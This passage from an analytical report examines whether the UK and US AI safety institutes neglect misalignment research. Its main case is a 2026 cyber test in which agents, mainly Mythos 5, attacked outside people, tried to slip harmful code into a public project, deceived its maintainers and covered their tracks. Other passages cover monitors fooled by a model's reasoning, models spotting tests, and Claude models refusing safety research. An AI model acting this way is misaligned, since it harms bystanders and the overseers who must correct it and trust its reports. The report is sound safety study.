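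AISI's job advertisements show a similar overlap. *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, from March 2026, required a substantial project in AI safety, security or alignment, and listed knowledge of the alignment literature as desirable but not essential. *Misuse Red Team*, from September 2026, offered the same salary range, £65,000 to £145,000, and listed experience in alignment or control as an advantage. It described the team's work as securing systems against "bad actors or misaligned AI systems," although its sample projects were mostly about human attackers.

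A security researcher could therefore get either job. But the alignment advertisement also listed questions that no capability test can answer, such as whether models have coherent goals of their own and whether they resist correction.

AISI also advertised jobs that called for skills outside cyber security. In mid-2026, it posted *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* to recruit for a Model Transparency team, which studies whether models can recognize tests, hide their reasoning or behave differently under observation. Experience in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, would count in an applicant's favor. Earlier that year, AISI had advertised for people to develop detailed loss-of-control scenarios and turn them into specifications for its red teams. These advertisements show only whom AISI wanted to hire.

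Anthropic has also used results from AISI's misalignment tests, which found Claude models refusing to help with safety research. According to AISI, Anthropic tested for these refusals and fixed the problem in its next release. Developers can evidently act on findings about a model's inclinations as readily as on security flaws.

### Money, staff and the Alignment Project

AISI's *About* gives a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, but doesn't divide either by research area, so these figures don't show what share of AISI's resources goes to misalignment.

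The clearest figures are for grants to outside researchers. AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, and chose 60.

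The recipients include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could govern AI systems, and Stanford researchers trying to make the results of training more predictable. AISI couldn't have found this range of expertise by hiring more hackers. AISI's *Our priority research areas* describes the project's aims partly in terms of security, as preventing actions that threaten "our collective security." But one of its two questions is still the older one of how to design systems that don't attempt such actions.

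The Alignment Project's grants go up to £1 million. AISI's *Grants* describes a separate Challenge Fund, covering subjects such as cyberattacks and misuse, with a limit of £200,000 per project. The published figures don't include the Challenge Fund's total, so they don't show how much more or less money alignment gets overall. The Alignment Project's £27 million also can't be compared with AISI's yearly budget, since much of it comes from partners and the projects may run for different lengths of time.

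The funding may not be steady. In February 2026, AISI said that applications for the next round would open that summer. It later wrote in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. AISI might have wanted to see results from the first 60 projects or had other priorities. The delay would support the crowding-out argument only if the money or staff went to misuse work instead.

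Grants also leave much of the resulting knowledge outside the institute. AISI's staff get some practice by reviewing proposals and advising the researchers, but they still need to recognize which findings matter and use them in their own tests.

### Counting AISI's blog posts

AISI's blog gives a rough idea of how its published work has changed. It carried 97 posts dated between February 5, 2024, and October 26, 2026. The table below sorts them by title and one-line summary, using this rule:

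- **Misuse or dangerous capability:** the post is mainly about people misusing AI, defenses against them, or what models can do in areas such as hacking and biology.
- **Misalignment or loss of control:** the post is mainly about models acting against people's intentions, or ways to detect, prevent or contain this.
- **Other:** everything else, including partnerships, general testing methods and AI's effects on users and society.

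| Year | Misuse or dangerous capability | Misalignment or loss of control | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6 | 1 | 16 | 23 |
| 2025 | 10 | 6 | 17 | 33 |
| 2026, to October 26 | 15 | 9 | 17 | 41 |
| Total | 31 | 16 | 50 | 97 |

Misuse and dangerous capability get about twice as many posts as misalignment and loss of control. But misalignment's share of the combined total rose from one in seven in 2024 to three in eight in 2025, and stayed there in 2026. If the cyber team's growing skill had crowded out work on misalignment, that share should have fallen.

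Some of the classifications are debatable. Three posts cover a model's ability to copy itself, escape from an isolated test system, or work out who is running a test. These abilities matter mainly for loss of control, but they count as dangerous capabilities under the rule. Moving the three posts would change the totals to 28 and 19. Two of the nine misalignment posts in 2026 are about a July incident in one of AISI's own cyber tests, so they don't reflect a plan to do more misalignment work.

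The count of blog posts does not measure money, staff or quality. A post about 60 grants counts the same as one about a single experiment. Polaroid's digital group would have looked healthy by a similar count of its patents. The blog may also understate AISI's work on misuse, because AISI withholds some sensitive methods and goals and its agenda omits details of its dual-use science work.

### CAISI's narrower job

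The Commerce Department gave the American institute more explicit orders when renaming it in June 2025. It told the institute to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to compare American AI systems with those of foreign rivals. The department did not include misalignment among the risks named in its announcement.

CAISI followed those orders in its published evaluations. In September 2025, it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on performance, cost, security and how often they repeated Chinese government narratives. In July 2026, it worked with AISI to test another Chinese model, Kimi K3, which trailed the leading American closed models in cyber capability. CAISI did address misaligned behavior in late 2025, when it described on its research blog how models had cheated in its cyber and coding tests,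 but it treated this mainly as a threat to the accuracy of the scores.

CAISI's budget is also only about one-eighth of AISI's, at $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. In April the government hired a director and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, would take over temporarily. CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

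By October 2026 it had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) It had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Its current expertise is therefore hard to judge, because it may be studying misaligned behavior without disclosing it.

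One public product did appear in October. It was DualChem, a benchmark that again dealt with a dangerous capability and is meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that it came from Scale, a private company working with the center.

CAISI's formal role has still grown. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to an October article in Lawfare on AI licensing. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) notes that CAISI plays a part in testing these models and, citing The Information, describes a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Supporters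 think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more money and influence, while critics fear the White House could alter or suppress CAISI's findings.

CAISI's part in the White House accord of September 2026 is less clear. President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. In early November, the administration still hadn't said how it would check on the companies. On December 3, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Someone in government will still need to know whether the auditors are asking the right questions about misalignment.

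None of this looks much like a competency trap. CAISI's orders, small budget and frequent changes of leadership are enough to explain its narrow output. The turnover doesn't seem to be a sign of the opposite problem, a failure trap, either, since the directors left for reasons other than the poor performance of a new testing method.

### Other explanations for the emphasis on misuse

Even AISI publishes more about misuse and dangerous capabilities than about misalignment. A competency trap is one possible explanation, but there are at least four others, and each would leave different evidence.

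| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Competency trap | Leaders want misalignment work and pay for it, but keep ending it early because experienced misuse teams get better results |
| Political mandate | The work changes soon after the orders do, whatever the staff are good at |
| Misuse is the nearer danger | Effort shifts promptly toward misalignment as evidence of it grows, without new orders |
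| Misalignment is hard to measure | Even teams with years of practice get unclear results |
| Division of labor | The institute relies on outside misalignment research, and knows enough to find mistakes in it |

Political mandate is the best explanation for CAISI's behavior. The White House could test this by ordering and funding misalignment evaluations. If CAISI quickly hired the right people and ran the tests, its orders had been the obstacle. If it spent the money on more cyber tests and called them work on loss of control, the more likely causes would be skill and habit. The explanation is weaker for AISI because its misalignment work grew in the months after its name changed.

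**The nearness of misuse** probably explains much of AISI's emphasis on it. Criminals can already use AI models, while the worst forms of misalignment remain uncertain, so an institute could reasonably put more effort into misuse without being in a competency trap. But AISI started work on loss of control in 2024, well before its own incident, so it didn't simply wait until that danger was present. From its report on the incident to late October 2026, AISI published five posts on misuse or misalignment, three of them about misalignment. This attention to misalignment after the incident fits the explanation, but the sample is tiny and two of the three posts were about the incident itself.

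**The difficulty of measurement** is harder to separate from a competency trap, because an unfamiliar method gives poor results at first in either case. The difference is whether the results improve with practice. MATS's *UK AISI Alignment Red Team* includes the alignment group's project list, which mentions promising work on making test environments more realistic and proposes automated searches for misbehavior, a method it describes as neglected. This suggests that misalignment tests still have room to improve. If the same team tested several more generations of models and its results became no more informative, lack of practice would no longer be a good explanation.

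Division of labor has some merit because AI companies have the fullest access to their own models, and independent groups such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have expertise that a government institute needn't duplicate. Irving once believed that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside the companies, but he later called this "a bad take" because their safety teams tend to pursue a fairly narrow set of strategies.

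Relying on others also runs into the problem Levinthal and March described, in which every organization waits for someone else to explore. An institute with no misalignment expertise also can't tell whether to believe a company's reassuring report. AISI has at least tried to avoid this, since its Model Transparency team's duties can include reviewing companies' safety cases. CAISI has published too little to show whether it could do the same.

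AISI as a whole doesn't meet the third test for a competency trap. Its skill in testing for misuse didn't keep it from setting up alignment teams, looking for unfamiliar specialists or paying for their research. There is less evidence that this work changes decisions. Anthropic's fix is one public example, but Irving says much of AISI's influence on governments happens behind the scenes, where outsiders can't check it.

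AISI could also lose some of its alignment knowledge. Irving is leaving to start a nonprofit alignment organization, though he will stay on as an adviser. In March's simulation, knowledge disappeared when the people who held it left before it had entered the organization's rules. AISI's knowledge will last longer if it is written into every team's procedures, including the cyber testers'.

A competency trap could still exist inside a single team. Cyber testers might keep running familiar tests in the usual way while their colleagues study how models misbehave. Budgets, job advertisements and blog posts can't rule this out, because they show that AISI has this expertise but not whether the cyber testers use it.

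## The British cyber test of July 2026 in which AI agents acted beyond their task

In July 2026, during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents acted against real people and organizations that had nothing to do with the test. The incident gives some evidence of whether AISI's cyber testers were using what their colleagues knew about misalignment.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise that compared a new cyber range, a simulated network for models to attack, with an existing one. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs. Between July 25 and July 28, agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. A maintainer spotted and rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

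| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The count of nine runs comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It does not show that Mythos 5 does this in about one run in five. Most of the 19 actions came from one long line of activity by a single agent, and the runs influenced one another because agents left material in public that later ones found and used. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, in its one affected run, used access that another company's agent had left exposed.

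The agents were trying to finish their assigned task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe no solution existed within the test's limits, which probably encouraged it to look outside them. But agents also went beyond the limits in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

### A test built around a human attacker

AISI designed the test to measure what a capable criminal could achieve with each model. It gave the agents internet access because a criminal would have it and the agents needed to download tools. On a closed network, the models would have looked less dangerous than they were. This reasoning treats the internet as a resource for the attacker, but the internet also lets an agent reach people outside the test.

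AISI also had the developers' cyber filters switched off, because they would have hidden the ability it wanted to measure. But the same filters can stop a model that behaves dangerously on its own initiative. Anthropic studied three similar incidents from its own tests and found that the filters on Fable 5, one of its public models, would have blocked all three.

Nobody had built a monitor to watch the runs live. A misuse test doesn't need one to produce its result, because testers can read the transcripts and count the completed steps afterward. They expect the harm to come later, if a criminal gets a similar model. But when an agent can cause harm by itself, the test is dangerous while it is running. These runs began on a Saturday, and reading the transcripts on Tuesday couldn't undo what an agent had done over the weekend.

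The instructions had a similar gap. According to OpenAI, they listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they weren't, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. A human security tester wouldn't usually need to be told that a stranger's software project was off limits.

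AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. The original judgment was probably right. In 2024, when the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks, an agent that strayed from its task could do little damage. The risk grew with the ability the test measured, but the scores did not measure that risk. The test still separated strong models from weak ones, so it was working well by its own standard. Levitt and March would have expected such a routine to survive because it kept meeting its target.

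### What AISI already knew

On July 21, four days before the runs began, AISI published a post reporting that every model it checked sometimes cheated in cyber evaluations. One case in the post resembles the incident. AISI had accidentally set up a cyber task that was impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, setting off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

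AISI responded by securing its systems further. It had also begun using an AI monitor to look for cheating in transcripts, and its staff read transcripts by hand to make sure cheating hadn't inflated any published score. These measures protected AISI's computers and results but did little to protect outsiders. The July 25 runs again combined open internet access with sometimes faulty instructions.

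The earlier case resembles the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, which exposed the same weakness as Three Mile Island but with less at stake. The comparison is a little unfair to AISI, because four days is not long to redesign a test and the July 21 post did warn that a single attempt on surrounding infrastructure could do significant harm. The post also noted that cheating could mislead users when success is hard to verify. Still, in practice AISI mostly treated a model that broke the rules as a problem of measurement and of its own security.

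Other warnings came that week. Also on July 21, OpenAI announced that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had broken into another company's systems during a cyber evaluation. On July 23, according to the list of posts on AISI's blog, another part of the institute reported early lessons from stress-testing the monitors that AI companies use internally. On July 25, the cyber testers started an evaluation without a purpose-built monitor.

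According to the incident report, AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, and only the cyber tests had open access by default. In the terms of March's simulation, some members of the organization held the better belief, but the official code for cyber testing did not yet reflect it.

### Was the cyber test a competency trap?

AISI's response is strong evidence that skill in misuse testing had not left it helpless. On the morning of July 28, its own security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The testing team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within about an hour of the discovery AISI had ended the runs and isolated the machines. It notified GitHub, the code-sharing site where much of the activity took place, contacted others who were affected, and published its account on August 4.

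The institute also had people who could study why the model had acted as it did. Four of the six researchers who later studied this had also worked on the sabotage scenarios that Souly and colleagues described. According to the crowding-out argument, an institute discovers it lacks such people only when it needs them.

The quick response is weaker evidence about the test itself, because the alert came from general security monitoring, up to three days after the unsanctioned activity began. A less conspicuous action might not have triggered it. AISI admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

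The cyber team's standard setup partly meets the three tests for a competency trap. AISI's skill at running cyber ranges grew through use, and a better alternative existed, since the team's colleagues were already restricting network access. Tighter controls might have made the ranges less realistic, and AISI still wants to preserve that realism, but a live monitor need not have reduced it much.

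The third test is whether skill kept the team from trying the alternative. There is no sign that the team tried live monitoring and dropped it because the familiar method gave better results. AISI's explanation is that it was slow to revisit a decision. Open internet access and disabled filters were also common in the field, so the cyber testers may have just followed common practice. It is only a guess, but a team with as much practice in containing agents as in measuring them might have cut off internet access sooner.

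Kaplan's law fits the evidence better. The test's designers treated the model as an instrument in someone else's hands, and the instructions listed targets but did not cover bystanders. Alignment experts worked elsewhere in the same institute, but the episode suggests that employing them is not enough if nobody asks them to review other teams' tests.

### What AISI changed

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for a cyber test instead of granting it by default. It also said it would introduce monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and check that each task can be solved within the rules. By October, Anthropic described open internet access as no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. On October 1, AISI published an update on its security changes and the work that remained.

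iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had also scanned about 40,000 older evaluation transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, for similar behavior it had missed. AISI arranged an independent review by METR and was giving METR the transcripts in October.

Anthropic tested whether its own monitors would have caught the incidents in its cyber evaluations. Monitors that block actions in real time caught the behavior reliably. A newer type, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, missed the incident involving Mythos 5 because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was at risk. A monitor that relies on a model's own account of its situation can repeat the model's mistakes.

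### Why Mythos 5 kept going

During the incident, Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated characters in the exercise. If that had been an honest mistake, clearer information should have corrected it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

An agent on a long task periodically summarizes its earlier work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its harmful code and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation without internet access. Separately, they asked it whether continuing would harm anyone.

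With about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the test. With all 16, it still continued in all 25 runs, meaning that it prepared or attempted an attack. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent.

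Clearer information therefore changed Mythos 5's answers much more than its actions. A tester who only asked the model about the situation would have found its answers reassuring. In one respect the model resembled the chess players in the eye-tracking study, who reported looking for another solution while their eyes stayed on the familiar one.

The researchers also catalogued 15 bad arguments that models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated. The most common, which appeared in 90 percent of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 12 percent of its answers, Mythos 5 treated the 2026 date as a sign of a simulation, although the model had been in use only since June 2026.

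All of these errors supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. Mythos 5 also made more of them than less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning, most likely aimed at completing the task. They suspect that training favored models that reason their way to whatever conclusion lets them finish, but they had no access to the training details. Anthropic, which had access, investigated the biased reasoning and found no single cause. It saw examples in training records, but they did not become more common as training went on.

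Six of the seven models compared often continued in situations where they answered that doing so would cause harm. This result depends somewhat on how the question was worded. When the question was just whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

### A hundred simulated versions

AISI then turned the incident into a propensity evaluation. It wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent has a cyber task with a stated target and a record of failed attempts. Another AI model simulates everything the agent can reach. The evaluation measures how far the agent goes toward attacking someone outside the task.

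AISI first reported results for GPT-6 Astra, which it tested before OpenAI released it. According to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the model attacked outsiders more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The October analysis added five Anthropic models and examined what each model wrote when it stopped short:

| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider | Main reason given for stopping short |
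|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The models in the last two rows have the same score, but a tester who looked only at the scores would miss that they gave different reasons for not going further. GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be too difficult, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might go further. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be wrong or outside its task.

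The low rates for the newer Anthropic models are also hard to interpret. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, while the newer models considered this much more often. They may be better behaved or better at recognizing when they are being tested. AISI says it can't confidently attribute the improvement to alignment.

GPT-6 Astra raises a different difficulty because, in 89 percent of runs, it correctly wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated. An agent that attacks a stranger it correctly believes to be fictional has still broken its instructions, but it might have acted differently toward a real one. But Mythos 5 wrote the same sort of thing about real people in July, and OpenAI has found a model describing its surroundings as simulated in 0.76 percent of the company's internal use. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend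 that evaluators count bad behavior as important evidence even when the model writes that nothing is real. That seems right as a reason to investigate, but the 32 percent figure isn't a forecast of what GPT-6 Astra would do on the open internet.

### Similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident* quotes OpenAI as saying that the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, were less likely than usual to refuse cyber tasks because OpenAI was testing their capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and attacked OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

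On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained access to outside systems during cyber evaluations. In August it found a fourth, which had happened in January. The models were told that they had no internet access, but the partner that built the evaluations had left it open by mistake. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, and 15 outside systems installed it.

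OpenAI's models broke through a barrier to reach the internet, Anthropic's reached it because a barrier was missing, and AISI's had permission to use it. But in all three cases, the testers had weakened the usual safeguards to measure cyber ability, and the agents attacked outsiders while trying to complete a hacking task.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of what had gone wrong. In July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly described the real internet as a simulation. By September, its researchers had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and examined activity inside the models, and it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and their behavior reckless. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based only on the model's statements. Better network configuration was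 the main remedy under the first explanation, but the second also required changes to how Anthropic trains and tests its models. It took alignment researchers to reach the second explanation.

### What cyber tests can reveal about misalignment

The clearest examples of misaligned behavior that these organizations disclosed that summer came from cyber evaluations. Tests designed to find misalignment had not prepared the organizations for this behavior. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a cyber exercise that could not be solved within the rules and that mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. It has since added one.

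Cyber tests are a likely place for such behavior to appear first because they give agents difficult goals, many hours to work and the skills to do damage, with the usual filters switched off. An agent that oversteps may also leave traces on someone else's computer, which are easier to recognize than a lapse in judgment. The incidents were also useful to alignment researchers, because AISI's sabotage testers had lacked a confirmed case of sabotage for tuning their grader. Within two months of the July runs, AISI had built 100 scenarios around a confirmed case of an agent attacking outsiders.

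It is less clear that misalignment is concentrated in cyber tests. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking, and found nothing else as serious. But the first stage of the search kept only the 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access. That filter was sensible for finding more break-ins, but it made the search a poor way to find misbehavior that doesn't involve the internet.

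The incidents also involve a narrow type of misalignment. Anthropic found no sign in its own cases that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. AISI's case was worse in some respects, because agents left material for one another and one edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it. AISI still attributes this behavior to the pursuit of the task. A cyber test is well suited to detecting agents that pursue a task too aggressively, but it might miss an agent that has other goals and completes the task within the rules.

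Making the tests safe will also change what we can learn from them. The July evidence was persuasive partly because the targets were real, but no responsible institute would leave internet access open to get more of it. Future evidence will have to come from records of ordinary use, or from closed ranges and simulations, where a model may detect that nothing is at stake.

An institute could also learn too narrow a lesson from the July test and start to think of misalignment as an agent breaking into the wrong computer. Its security staff would be good at detecting such break-ins, and its scores would improve as models learned to stay within bounds. But a model that quietly did poor work on a safety experiment would cause no unusual network traffic, and no outside programmer would be there to reject its code.
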